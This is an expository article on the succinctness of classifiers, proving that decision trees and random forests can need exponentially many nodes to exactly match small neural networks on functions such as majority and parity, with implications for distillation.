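# Succinctness and the Limits of Distilling Neural Networks into Decision Trees and Forests

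## What succinctness means for classifiers

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each input, such as "approve" or "refuse" to a loan application. A neural network, a decision tree and a logical formula can all represent the same classifier, but the space they need can differ enormously. One kind of model is more succinct than another when it can represent the same functions in far less space.

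The subject matters in practice because many researchers would like to replace an opaque neural network with a model that a person can read and a program can check, usually a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple tests. In this process, called distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a given "teacher" model. Engineers also distil models to reduce the computing power needed to run them, but *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) describes a growing body of work that uses distillation for interpretability, studying a network through the closest model in a more transparent class.

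Some papers from the summer of 2026 illustrate the trees that distillation produces. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) takes the networks that control a group of communicating agents and fits one tree per agent, using 100,000 recorded pairs of situation and action. With at most 15 tests on any path, a tree has about 1,800 internal nodes; with at most 20, it has about 4,200. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reduces a power grid controller to 199 nodes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the number of leaves as a proxy for interpretability and prunes its trees accordingly. The goal is a small tree, but for some quite small networks, provably no small tree exists.

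### Four kinds of model and their sizes

The proofs deal with Boolean functions, which take n inputs, each 0 or 1, and return 0 or 1. Numeric data can also be used, since a test such as "income above 40,000?" turns a number into a 0 or a 1. Two Boolean functions, majority and parity, come up often. Majority takes an odd number of inputs and returns 1 when more than half of them are 1. Parity returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The majority of three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ is small enough to write out in full in every kind of model. The definitions and size measures come from *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023), where XAI stands for explainable AI.

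A decision tree starts at a root node, which tests one input variable. Each value, 0 or 1, leads to another node, which is either a test of another variable or a leaf that gives the output. The size of the tree is its number of nodes, including leaves. For example, a tree for the majority of three inputs can test x₁ at the root. If x₁ = 0, both other inputs must be 1 for a majority, so the tree tests x₂, outputs 0 if x₂ = 0, and otherwise tests x₃ and outputs its value. If x₁ = 1, one more 1 is enough, so the tree tests x₂, outputs 1 if x₂ = 1, and otherwise tests x₃ and outputs its value. This tree has five tests and six leaves, for a total of 11 nodes. No smaller tree computes the majority, because testing any variable first leaves the AND of the other two on one branch and their OR on the other, and each of these takes two tests.

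A random forest is a set of decision trees whose leaves carry +1 or −1. Each tree has one vote, and the forest outputs 1 when the votes sum to at least 0. Its size is the total number of nodes in its trees. A forest can compute the majority of three inputs with three trees, each of which tests one input and votes +1 if that input is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The votes sum to 1 when two inputs are 1, and to −1 when only one is. Each tree has three nodes, so the forest has 9, slightly fewer than the 11 in a single tree. But each further input adds only three nodes to the forest, so 101 inputs take 303, whereas a single tree for majority grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as the next section proves.

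Boosted trees are a forest in which each tree has a weight w and votes +w or −w. The same three trees compute majority if each has weight 1. Raising the first tree's weight to 2 makes them compute x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) instead. The size includes the bits needed to write the weights, so boosted trees for the majority of three have 9 nodes and 3 bits of weights. Popular software such as XGBoost and LightGBM produces a common variant with weights on the leaves instead of the trees.

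The proofs model a neural network as a multilayer perceptron. Its neurons are threshold gates, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results, and output 1 when the sum reaches a fixed threshold. The gates are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, with a single gate at the end. One gate is enough to compute the majority of three inputs, by testing whether x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2. The size of a perceptron is its number of connections plus the number of bits in its weights and thresholds. The majority gate has 3 connections, 3 one-bit weights and a two-bit threshold. The perceptron is an idealization, since networks used in practice have smoother neurons and graded inputs, but it is fairly close to the "binarized" networks that engineers build using only +1 and −1 as weights.

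The differences between 11, 9 and 8 mean little, because the measures count different things (nodes in one case, connections and bits in another) and the theory compares only how sizes grow.

### The definition

A function has many descriptions in the same language. Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (2000), in *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, illustrate this with the fact that today is Monday, which can be written as "monday", "not not monday", or "monday, and it rains or it does not rain". A fair comparison of two languages has to use the shortest description in each.

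*The Comparative Linguistics of Knowledge Representation* (Gogic, Kautz and colleagues, 1995) introduced a method for ranking formalisms by their "representational succinctness" and included decision trees in the ranking. The standard wording of the definition of succinctness comes from *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002), which credits the earlier paper. Knowledge compilation means translating a formula or model once, however much computation that takes, into a language in which later questions about it can be answered quickly. Adapted to classifiers, the definition is as follows.

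> Language A is at least as succinct as language B if there is a polynomial p such that each model M in B has an equivalent in A of size at most p(size of M).

"Equivalent" means giving the same output on every possible input. The polynomial comes first and has to serve for all of B; picking a new one for each model would make the condition empty. If A is at least as succinct as B and the reverse fails, A is strictly more succinct. "Language" here covers any class of models seen as a way of writing down Boolean functions. (Darwiche and Marquis reserve the term "representation language" for languages that people can read and write with some ease. They add that the most powerful targets for compilation do not qualify, which is worth remembering whenever "compact" starts to sound like "readable".)

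Darwiche and Marquis stress that their definition of succinctness requires only that a small equivalent exist, not that it can be computed quickly. A polynomial-size translation guarantees a small equivalent for every model, while a polynomial-time translation also provides an algorithm that produces it in a polynomial number of steps. An algorithm cannot write more nodes than it has steps, so every polynomial-time translation is also a polynomial-size one. The converse can fail, because a small equivalent may exist but take exponentially long to find. De Colnet and Marquis point out that a slow translation can still be worthwhile if the user has many queries to run on the result, since the translation is done only once. If there is no polynomial-size translation, however, more time or a better algorithm does not help, because for some models even the smallest equivalent is too large to write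 down.

### Why the line runs between polynomial and exponential

The table compares three rates of growth. The 3n column gives the size of the random forest for majority on n inputs. Majority is defined only for odd n, so the values for even n are included only to show the trend.

| n | 3n | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 60 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 150 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
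| 100 | 300 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Doubling the number of inputs, n, multiplies n³ by eight but squares 2ⁿ. At 100 inputs, a model with n³ nodes fits on a laptop, while one with 2ⁿ nodes is too large for any storage device.

A more technical reason is that a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial, so translations can be chained. If translating from B to A at most squares the size, and translating from C to B at most cubes it, then translating from C to A through B at most raises it to the sixth power. Many languages can therefore be ranked without a separate proof for each pair. The ranking also does not depend on minor choices in how size is measured, such as whether one counts all the nodes of a tree or only its leaves.

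The line between polynomial and exponential growth is convenient, but it can be misleading for small inputs. The polynomial n¹⁰ is larger than 2ⁿ for every n from 2 to 58, while the exponential 1.1ⁿ is only about 117 at n = 50.

Succinctness comparisons also ignore constant factors, as an example from de Colnet and Marquis shows. One can turn boosted trees with whole-number weights into a random forest by replacing a tree of weight w with w copies of itself (flipping the votes if w is negative). If every weight has a fixed number of bits, this counts as a polynomial-size translation, so boosted trees and random forests are equally succinct. But with 32-bit weights, a single tree may need more than four billion copies. De Colnet and Marquis call this translation impractical and let weights have any number of bits, which allows boosted trees to rank as more succinct than random forests. At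 least one step of their ranking therefore depends on how one counts the space for numbers.

Most importantly, the distinction between polynomial and exponential size concerns what computers can handle. A tree with n² nodes is polynomial in size, but with 100 inputs it has 10,000 nodes, and theorems about succinctness don't make a tree that large intelligible to people.

### How to read a separation

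Even if every known translation of networks into trees makes them exponentially larger, a better translation may exist. Cadoli and colleagues ask whether such growth is due to the particular translation or is intrinsic. A separation answers this question by proving that no polynomial-size translation exists from one language to another. The usual way to prove a separation is to exhibit a family of functions, one for each n, that stay small in the first language but outgrow every polynomial in the second.

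The same function can have a short representation in one logical language and a very long one in another. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of variables or negated variables. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, where each term is an AND of variables or negated variables. Consider the function on n pairs of inputs that is 1 when exactly one input in every pair is 1. *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (Čepek and Glišić, 2024) uses this function for a similar comparison. CNF needs only two short clauses per pair, "at least one of them" and "not both". In DNF, a term that left out a variable would accept some input it should reject, because flipping any single bit of an accepted input breaks the condition for one of the pairs. Each term must therefore mention all 2n variables,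 so it accepts only one input, and the formula needs a separate term for each of the 2ⁿ accepted inputs. For 20 pairs, the CNF formula has 40 clauses and the DNF formula has 1,048,576 terms.

The negation of the function has a small DNF but only huge CNFs. The two languages are therefore incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as succinct as the other. A separation in one direction is not enough to show that a language is better overall.

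A succinctness separation also doesn't apply to most individual models. It rules out a guarantee that every network has a small equivalent tree, but a particular network may still have one. For example, a network with a million connections may compute only the value of x₁, in which case a tree of three nodes is equivalent to it. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a lower bound of this sort is existential, since one family of examples is enough to prove it, while the guarantee that a translation stays small is universal. They apply the idea to an idealized version of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and find families of languages for which the smallest equivalent recurrent network is exponentially larger than the transformer.

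A separation doesn't establish how often trained networks resemble the bad cases. Boix-Adserà expects no useful distillation for arbitrary networks, and looks instead for structure in the trained weights that would make it possible. He also grants that networks can and do learn functions without small trees. That seems the right default, because we can't infer from the worst network in a class whether a particular one can be usefully distilled.

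### Equivalence and fidelity

Most distilled trees are not equivalent to their teachers and are not expected to be. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which student and teacher agree. Boix-Adserà uses the error, which is one minus fidelity. It is the probability that g(x) ≠ f(x), where f is the teacher, g is the student, and x is drawn at random from the distribution.

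The majority of three shows how far apart the two notions are. A tree that tests x₁ and outputs its value has 3 nodes, while the exact tree has 11. The smaller tree is wrong on two of the eight inputs, the ones where x₂ and x₃ agree with each other and differ from x₁. Its fidelity is 75% if all eight inputs are equally likely, 100% if those two never occur in the data, and 0% if only those two occur. Fidelity depends on the distribution as well as the two models, so a fidelity figure means very little without its distribution.

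A test set cannot establish equivalence either, except for very small n. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* measures fidelity on 20,000 held-out pairs of situation and action. A classifier with 50 Boolean features has about 10¹⁵ possible inputs, so 20,000 of them would be about one in 56 billion.

A larger model does not always match the network more closely. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, a tree of 199 nodes picks the network's first choice in 78.3% of test states, while a random forest with 190,628 nodes does so in only 63.3%. The paper gives the training data as the likely explanation. They contain three randomly sampled actions per state, and the forest may average over these inconsistent labels while the small tree picks the dominant one. The tree's agreement rises to 99.9% when the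 comparison includes the top three actions, so many of its misses are probably near misses.

How much disagreement between the tree and the network matters depends on what the tree is for. If the tree replaces the network, proofs about the tree apply to the model in use, and low fidelity means only that the tree may perform worse, or possibly better, than the network. If the network stays in use and the tree serves to explain it, the explanation is false wherever the two disagree. De Colnet and Marquis therefore insist that the translated model be equivalent to the original, so that an explanation that is rigorous for the translated model is also rigorous for the original.

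### The map of eleven languages

The central result on exact translation is de Colnet and Marquis's 2023 map of eleven languages. For every pair, it records whether a polynomial-size translation exists and whether one can be computed in polynomial time. Ten of the eleven languages fall into a neat order.

| Position | Languages |
|---|---|
| Most succinct | Multilayer perceptrons; binarized neural networks; threshold circuits with arbitrary whole-number weights; threshold circuits with small weights |
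| Next | Boosted trees with weights on the trees; boosted trees with weights on the leaves |
| Next | Random forests |
| Next | CNF formulas; DNF formulas |
| Least succinct | Single decision trees |

(A threshold circuit is a network of threshold gates that need not be arranged in layers.) Every language has a polynomial-time translation into each language on the rows above it, but no language has even a polynomial-size translation into one on a row below. Languages on the same row can be translated into each other, except CNF and DNF, which are incomparable. The placement of random forests above these formulas draws on *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2022), which shows that either kind of formula can be translated into a forest in linear time and that no polynomial-size translation exists in the other direction.

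The eleventh language, decomposable negation normal form (DNNF), consists of circuits of AND and OR gates in which the branches that meet at an AND gate never share a variable. It is more succinct than DNF and single trees, less succinct than the networks, and incomparable with CNF, random forests and boosted trees.

The top and bottom rows of the table, networks and decision trees, matter most for distillation in practice. Any decision tree can be converted into a network without a large increase in size, but there is no guarantee that a network can be converted into a small tree, or even a small forest. The majority function is enough to separate forests from single trees, and parity separates networks from boosted trees.

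Wherever this map guarantees equivalents of polynomial size, there also happens to be a polynomial-time algorithm that produces them. Most of these algorithms run in linear time. One exception is the conversion of circuits with large weights into circuits with small ones, which de Colnet and Marquis warn may be impractical. The map covers only translations that work for a whole language, so finding a small tree for a particular network that has one may still be hard. It also sets no limit on the depth of the trees, although people who train forests commonly do. De Colnet and Marquis leave that case to future work.

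Proofs about exact translation can show that no small tree exists, but only for functions chosen for the purpose. Other proofs address which explanation queries (precise questions about a model's behaviour) each language makes easy, what changes when trees may make some errors, and how hard it is to find a small tree when one exists. Worst-case proofs cannot establish how large the trees for trained models are in practice. That requires measurement, and the results hold only for the models and data tested. The mathematics also does not address the assumption that people can follow a small tree, but experiments with human readers provide evidence about it.

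## Proofs that one decision tree can need exponential size

De Colnet and Marquis rank random forests above single decision trees because a forest needs only 3n nodes for majority, while every single tree for it is exponentially large. They treat the size of the tree as a known fact and do not prove it. The proof is short, and it also gives the exact size of the smallest tree. (Their version of majority already returns 1 at ⌊n/2⌋ ones, one fewer than "more than half" when n is odd. This alters the counts a little but not the rate of growth.)

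### The smallest tree for majority

A "variable" is one of the n bits, and an "input" is a setting of all n bits. Let n be odd and m = (n+1)/2, the smallest number of ones that makes a majority. The smallest tree for majority has exactly 2·C(n, m) leaves, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items out of n.

No tree can have fewer. In any tree that computes majority, at least m of the tests on the path to a leaf with output 1 must return 1. If fewer did, setting the path's untested variables to 0 would give an input with fewer than m ones that still reaches the leaf, and the tree would wrongly output 1.

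If an input has exactly m ones, the m ones on the path to its leaf are all the ones it has, and every other variable is 0. The path therefore determines the whole input, so two different inputs with exactly m ones cannot end at the same leaf. There are C(n, m) such inputs, so the tree has at least C(n, m) leaves with output 1. The same argument with 0 and 1 swapped gives another C(n, m) leaves with output 0, one for each input with exactly m zeros.

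A simple tree meets this count. It tests x₁, x₂, x₃, … in order and stops as soon as it finds m ones or m zeros. Every path to a leaf with output 1 contains exactly m ones. Setting the untested variables to zero gives each of these leaves a different input with exactly m ones, so there are at most C(n, m) of them. The same bound holds for the leaves with output 0.

For n = 3, the tree has six leaves. The brackets at each leaf show the one input with exactly two ones or exactly two zeros that ends there.

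```
x₁ = 0
├── x₂ = 0 ............ output 0   (001)
└── x₂ = 1
    ├── x₃ = 0 ........ output 0   (010)
    └── x₃ = 1 ........ output 1   (011)
x₁ = 1
├── x₂ = 0
│   ├── x₃ = 0 ........ output 0   (100)
│   └── x₃ = 1 ........ output 1   (101)
└── x₂ = 1 ............ output 1   (110)
```

The two unanimous inputs, 000 and 111, share leaves with 001 and 110 respectively. A tree has one fewer test than leaves, so the total is 4·C(n, m) − 1 nodes. For the majority of three, this gives the 11 nodes counted earlier.

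| n | Leaves of the smallest tree | Nodes of the smallest tree | Nodes of the forest | Size of one threshold gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| 11 | 924 | 1,847 | 33 | 25 |
| 21 | 705,432 | 1,410,863 | 63 | 46 |
| 101 | about 4 × 10²⁹ | about 8 × 10²⁹ | 303 | 208 |

For large n, adding two variables multiplies the number of leaves by almost four. The count is always at least 2ⁿ/√n, which outgrows every polynomial in 3n, so forests cannot always be translated into single trees of polynomial size. The other direction is trivial, since relabelling a single tree's 0 leaves as −1 turns it into a forest of one tree. Random forests are therefore strictly more succinct than single trees.

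The last column shows the same separation for neural networks, since one threshold gate can compute majority. Even a single neuron can therefore compute a function that requires a decision tree of exponential size.

### Why the tree has to be so large

The tree drawn for n = 3 already repeats a test. It tests x₃ twice, once after the values 0 and 1 and once after 1 and 0. Both copies give the same results, because only the counts matter at that point, and each branch has seen one 0 and one 1. The tree still needs both copies because its branches cannot rejoin.

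With 101 variables, no path can stop before its 51st test, so after 50 tests the tree has 2⁵⁰ branches, about 10¹⁵. Only 51 different tallies are possible at that point, from no ones to 50, but the tree has a separate node for every order in which the same tally can occur. Stopping early saves little, because a tree that always tested all 101 variables would have about 2.5 × 10³⁰ leaves, only about six times as many as the smallest tree.

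A binary decision diagram is like a decision tree except that branches may rejoin. For majority it needs one test node for each combination of ones and zeros found so far, with both numbers below m, plus two output nodes. That is m² + 2 nodes, or 2,603 for 101 variables. Kumano and Akutsu (2022), in *Comparison of the Representational Power of Random Forests, Binary Decision Diagrams, and Neural Networks*, make the same contrast with parity, for which a diagram grows linearly and a tree exponentially. Since the diagram also tests one variable at a time, most of the blame falls on the tree shape. (A tree whose tests could ask "are at least 51 variables equal to 1?" would need only one test, but that test is the threshold gate again.)

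Any single prediction is still easy to trace, because it takes between 51 and 101 tests however large the tree is. But the whole tree is too large for anyone to write down or read.

### Forests with only a few trees

A forest of three or five larger trees might seem a fair compromise when one tree is too large and 101 trees are too many to follow, and there is a computational reason to want one. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies five explanation queries, including finding the smallest change to an input that alters the output. Four of the five can be answered in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed. The fifth, finding the smallest set of variables that guarantees the output, is NP-hard even for a single tree. Shrinking the trees doesn't help in the same way, because under standard assumptions all five queries stay intractable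 for forests of many constant-size trees. Bassan and colleagues therefore prefer fewer, deeper trees to many shallow ones.

A forest can always be merged into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, and labeling each final leaf with the trees' majority vote. *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (Komusiewicz, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) shows that merging ℓ trees with at most s tests each in this way gives a tree with at most (s+1)^ℓ − 1 tests. For a fixed number of trees, this bound is polynomial in s, so the gap between forests and single trees can become exponential only as the number of trees grows.

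Polynomial growth can still produce a very large tree. For example, merging five trees with 15 tests each could give a single tree with as many as 1,048,575 tests. Komusiewicz and colleagues construct data on which growth of this kind is unavoidable. Each example is a list of ℓ whole numbers, each tree votes on whether one of the numbers is even, and the data contains only the examples where the vote is as close as possible. For five trees with 15 tests each, their bound implies that a single tree needs at least 3,276 tests to classify these examples correctly, even with no requirement on any other input. This is far below 1,048,575, but they conjecture that the lower bound can be raised.

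Kumano and Akutsu ask what happens to majority when the forest may have only T trees, where T is odd and smaller than n. They prove that the number of nodes must grow at least in proportion to

(2ⁿ/√n)^(2/(T+1)).

The proof extends the argument about shared leaves. When a forest of T trees outputs 1, at least (T+1)/2 of the trees vote for 1. Suppose two different inputs with exactly m ones reach the same leaf in each of at least (T+1)/2 trees, and all these leaves vote for 1. Some variable is 1 in the first input and 0 in the second, so none of these trees tests it on the path to the shared leaf. Changing that variable to 0 in the first input does not change these votes. The forest still outputs 1, although the input now has only m − 1 ones, which is a contradiction.

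Any two such inputs therefore share fewer than (T+1)/2 of the leaves that vote for 1. If we pick, for each input, (T+1)/2 of the leaves it reaches that vote for 1, no two inputs have the same selection. A forest with h leaves that vote for 1 allows at most h^((T+1)/2) selections, so h^((T+1)/2) must be at least C(n, m). The same holds for the leaves that vote for 0, so the forest has at least 2·C(n, m)^(2/(T+1)) leaves. For T = 1, this equals the bound for a single tree.

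For the majority of 101 variables, the bound works out as follows.

| Number of trees | Leaves in the whole forest, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 4 × 10²⁹ |
| 3 | about 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 11 | about 150,000 |
| 21 | about 900 |

The forest of 101 one-test trees has 202 leaves. Merging it into three or five trees that a person might read one after another is infeasible, and even 11 trees would need about 14,000 leaves each on average. The same bound means that preferring fewer, deeper trees does not help here. With three trees, the algorithms may well run in time polynomial in the size of the forest, but the forest would have about 10¹⁵ leaves. In general, the bound grows faster than every polynomial as long as T grows more slowly than n/log n.

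It quickly becomes weak for larger T, and the minimum of 900 leaves for 21 trees may be far too low. Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu (2023), in *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees*, instead ask how few extra nodes are needed to remove only a few trees. For any constant c, they build a forest for majority with n − 2c trees, each with at most on the order of n^(c+1) nodes.

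The construction is easiest to follow for c = 1, where two trees must be removed. Each remaining tree first tests x₁ and x₂, then handles one of the other variables.

- If x₁ and x₂ differ, they cancel out, and each tree simply votes according to its own variable.
- If both are 1, the forest needs one extra vote for 1. The tree whose variable is the first 0 among the rest supplies it.
- If both are 0, the forest has to lose one vote for 1. Each tree whose variable is 1 therefore votes for 1 only if some later variable is 1 too, so the last 1 doesn't count.

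Dropping two trees increases the size only modestly, but each further pair raises the exponent by one. If c grows with n, the size of the construction becomes exponential, and Akutsu and colleagues say the gap between this and the lower bound is still large.

The trick also requires every tree in the original forest to be a single test. For forests of larger trees, Akutsu and colleagues can remove two trees only by accepting some errors. Under their bound, keeping the error to at most 1/32 can make trees of r nodes grow to the order of r²¹ nodes. That is polynomial, but too large a bound to be useful even for trees of ten nodes. They leave open whether even a few trees can be removed from a general forest without any error or exponential growth.

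### How artificial the example is

Majority is close to what an ordinary linear classifier computes. Such a classifier is a threshold gate applied to the features of the data, and when many weak signals have similar weights, it more or less counts them. For example, a spam filter may count suspicious words, and a medical score may count risk factors.

The same argument works for other thresholds. For the rule "at least k of the n variables are 1", it gives C(n, k) leaves with output 1 and C(n, k−1) with output 0, for a total of C(n+1, k). With 101 variables, "at least one" takes 102 leaves, "at least two" takes 5,151 and "at least three" takes 171,700. A checklist that a nurse could apply in a minute can therefore need a tree too large to read, although for any fixed k the growth is only polynomial, so this doesn't give an exponential separation.

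The size of the tree needed depends heavily on how similar the weights are. If the weights halve from one variable to the next, as in 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, a tree can test the variables from heaviest to lightest. Each test then settles the outcome on one of its two branches, so n variables need at most n tests and 2n + 1 nodes. If five variables weigh so much that the others together can never change the outcome, 32 leaves are enough, however many other variables there are.

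However, the dominance must be nearly complete to keep an exact tree small. For example, a function might have 100 variables of weight 1 and one of weight 50, and output 1 when the weighted sum exceeds half the total weight. If the heavy variable is 1, the output still depends on whether at least 26 of the other 100 are 1. A tree for that restricted function needs about 9 × 10²³ leaves, and the full tree needs at least as many because fixing a variable never makes a tree larger. A tree that tests only the heavy variable has three nodes and is wrong on about two in ten million inputs if all are equally likely. So even when an exact tree must be enormous, a good approximate one may be small. Separate proofs address the size of approximate trees, and they also cover majority.

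Another assumption is that every combination of the variables' values can occur. Suppose the 101 variables are all tests on the same number, such as "income above 10,000?", "income above 11,000?" and so on. More than half of them are true exactly when the 51st is, so a tree with a single test computes their majority on every input that can occur. Real features lie somewhere between this case and full independence, and only measurements on trained models can establish where.

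There is little reason to replace a majority gate on its own with a tree. "Count the ones and see whether there are more than 50" is already a clear description, and Bassan and colleagues list single linear models as easy for several explanation queries. One of these is to find the smallest set of variables that guarantees the output, which is NP-hard for a single tree. For majority, any m variables that agree with the outcome form such a set. A tree becomes more useful when the gate is part of a larger network that nobody can describe so simply. But if fixing some of the network's variables leaves the majority of 101 others, every equivalent tree has at least 4 × 10²⁹ leaves, whatever else the network computes.

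## Proofs that a forest can need exponential size where a network does not

A single tree that computes majority must be much larger than a forest that does, but majority can't separate forests from networks, because small forests and small networks can both compute it. Separating them requires a function that a small network can compute but that even many small trees cannot compute by voting. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, is such a function, and the network needs only one hidden layer (a single layer of gates between the inputs and the output gate).

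### A small network for parity

A single threshold gate cannot compute parity, even for two inputs. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so its threshold θ must be positive. It must output 1 when only one input is 1, so each weight must be at least θ. The two weights then sum to at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the gate also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, where parity is 0. *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015) credits Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert with observing that a single gate gets at most three of the four input combinations right.

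A hidden layer of n gates solves the problem. Each hidden gate gives every input the weight 1, and gate j outputs 1 when at least j inputs are 1. If k inputs are 1, gates 1 to k output 1 and the others output 0. The output gate then computes the alternating sum

h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ + …

and outputs 1 when the sum is at least 1. The first k hidden gates contribute +1, −1, +1 and so on, which adds up to 1 if k is odd and to 0 if k is even. For three inputs, the network works as follows.

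| Inputs equal to 1 | h₁ (at least 1) | h₂ (at least 2) | h₃ (at least 3) | h₁ − h₂ + h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This network has four gates and 12 connections. Each weight is +1 or −1 and takes one bit, and the four thresholds take 6 bits in total, so the size is 12 + 12 + 6 = 30. For 20 inputs, the network has 21 gates, 420 connections, 420 bits of weights and 75 bits of thresholds, so its size is 915.

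A single tree must be far larger. Flipping any one variable changes the parity, so every path must test all n variables. Otherwise, two inputs that differ only in an untested variable would reach the same leaf. The tree therefore has a separate leaf for each of the 2ⁿ inputs. Three variables require 8 leaves, while 20 require 1,048,576 leaves and 2,097,151 nodes in total.

The network has n² + n connections, which is close to the minimum for this design. *Average-Case Lower Bounds and Satisfiability Algorithms for Small Threshold Circuits* reports a proof by Paturi and Saks that circuits with one hidden layer of majority gates need about n² connections to compute parity, up to logarithmic factors. Deeper circuits need fewer. In *Size–Depth Tradeoffs for Threshold Circuits* (1997), Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1+cθ^(−d)) connections, where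 c and θ are positive constants and θ is at most 3. Known constructions match this bound except for the values of the constants. The exponent falls quickly towards 1 as d grows, but at any fixed depth the number of connections still grows faster than a constant multiple of n. All these numbers are polynomial, so the separation holds whichever design is used.

### Rewriting a forest as a sum of terms

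A forest might still split the computation among many small trees, as it does for majority. To rule this out, de Colnet and Marquis first rewrite the forest in a form that doesn't use trees.

Each leaf corresponds to a term, the AND of the test results on its path, and an input reaches the leaf exactly when the term is 1. For example, consider a tree that votes +1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 when they agree. It has four leaves, and its vote equals

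(x₁ AND NOT x₂) + (NOT x₁ AND x₂) − (x₁ AND x₂) − (NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂).

Exactly one of the four terms is 1 on any input, so the sum equals the vote of the leaf that the input reaches. If the tree has a weight, that weight multiplies each term, and if the leaves have weights, those become the coefficients. Adding up all the trees gives one weighted sum with at most one term per leaf, and the forest outputs 1 when this sum is at least 0.

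The forest is now a single threshold gate fed by AND gates. So if parity needs many AND gates in such a circuit, a forest that computes parity needs at least as many leaves.

### The exponential lower bound

In 1997, Mikael Goldmann proved that a threshold gate over AND gates needs at least

¼ · (4/3)^(n/2)

Goldmann's theorem gives a lower bound on the number of AND gates needed to compute parity, once n is large enough. De Colnet and Marquis use this theorem to separate networks from boosted trees. Goldmann proved it by random restriction, which sets a random selection of the inputs to random values. A single unfavorable value turns an AND gate into the constant 0, whereas parity becomes the parity of the remaining inputs, or its negation.

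*Polynomials that Sign Represent Parity and Descartes' Rule of Signs* (Basu, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2018) raised the bound to (3/2)ⁿ with a much simpler proof by induction, which is short enough to give in full.

Let L(n) be the smallest number of terms in any weighted sum that is positive when the parity of n inputs is 1 and negative when it is 0. Reversing all the signs doesn't change the number of terms, so the same minimum applies to the opposite of parity. (A forest's total may also be exactly 0 on an odd input. Adding a tiny amount to every leaf of one tree removes these ties without adding any terms.)

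For one input, the only possible terms are x₁, NOT x₁ and the constant 1. No multiple of any one term is positive for x₁ = 1 and negative for x₁ = 0, so L(1) is 2.

For n inputs, take a sum with the fewest terms and sort its terms by what they contain.

- A is the part whose terms contain xₙ, with xₙ removed from them.
- B is the part whose terms contain NOT xₙ, with NOT xₙ removed.
- C is the part whose terms contain neither.

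Setting xₙ = 0 leaves B + C, which must compute the parity of the other n − 1 inputs. Setting xₙ = 1 leaves A + C, which must compute the opposite. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives B − A. This difference is positive when the parity of the n − 1 inputs is 1, because B + C is then positive and A + C negative, and it is negative when the parity is 0, because the signs are reversed. So B − A also computes the parity of the n − 1 inputs.

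Each pair of parts must therefore have at least L(n−1) terms between them. Adding up the three pairs counts every part twice, so the total number of terms is at least (3/2)·L(n−1). Each additional input multiplies the minimum by at least 3/2, so every forest for parity has at least (3/2)ⁿ leaves.

| n | Size of the network | Goldmann's bound | Bound of Basu and colleagues | Leaves of a single tree |
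|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 915 | 4 | 3,326 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 20,781 | about 440,000 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 200 | 81,754 | about 8 × 10¹¹ | about 1.7 × 10³⁵ | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 400 | 323,899 | about 2.4 × 10²⁴ | about 2.7 × 10⁷⁰ | about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ |

Goldmann's theorem is proven only for n above some unspecified threshold, so the values in its column only illustrate how the bound grows. The bound of Basu and colleagues holds for every n.

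Both bounds apply to random forests and boosted trees, with any real weights on the trees or the leaves. They don't depend on how the forest was trained or on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. Networks can also reproduce any forest at polynomial size, as shown below, so they are strictly more succinct than forests.

A forest can still improve on a single tree. For three variables, four terms each accept one odd input, and 1 minus twice their sum is +1 on even inputs and −1 on odd ones. Counting the constant 1, this takes five terms, the fewest possible because the induction gives a lower bound of 4.5. For more variables, Basu and colleagues divide them into groups of three and multiply the groups' sums. A product of terms on different variables is also a term, so the result has 5^(n/3) terms, or about 1.71ⁿ.

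Each term then becomes a small tree with its weight on one leaf. For 60 inputs, this gives boosted trees with at most 1.2 × 10¹⁶ nodes, about 200 times fewer than the single tree but still far too many to be practical. The construction does not help a random forest, because the forest would have to replace the weights with copies of the trees, and the weights add up to 9^(n/3), which is more than 2ⁿ.

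### Shallow trees cannot compute parity at all

The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests on any path. If every tree has depth below n, the forest cannot compute the parity of n inputs, however many trees it has.

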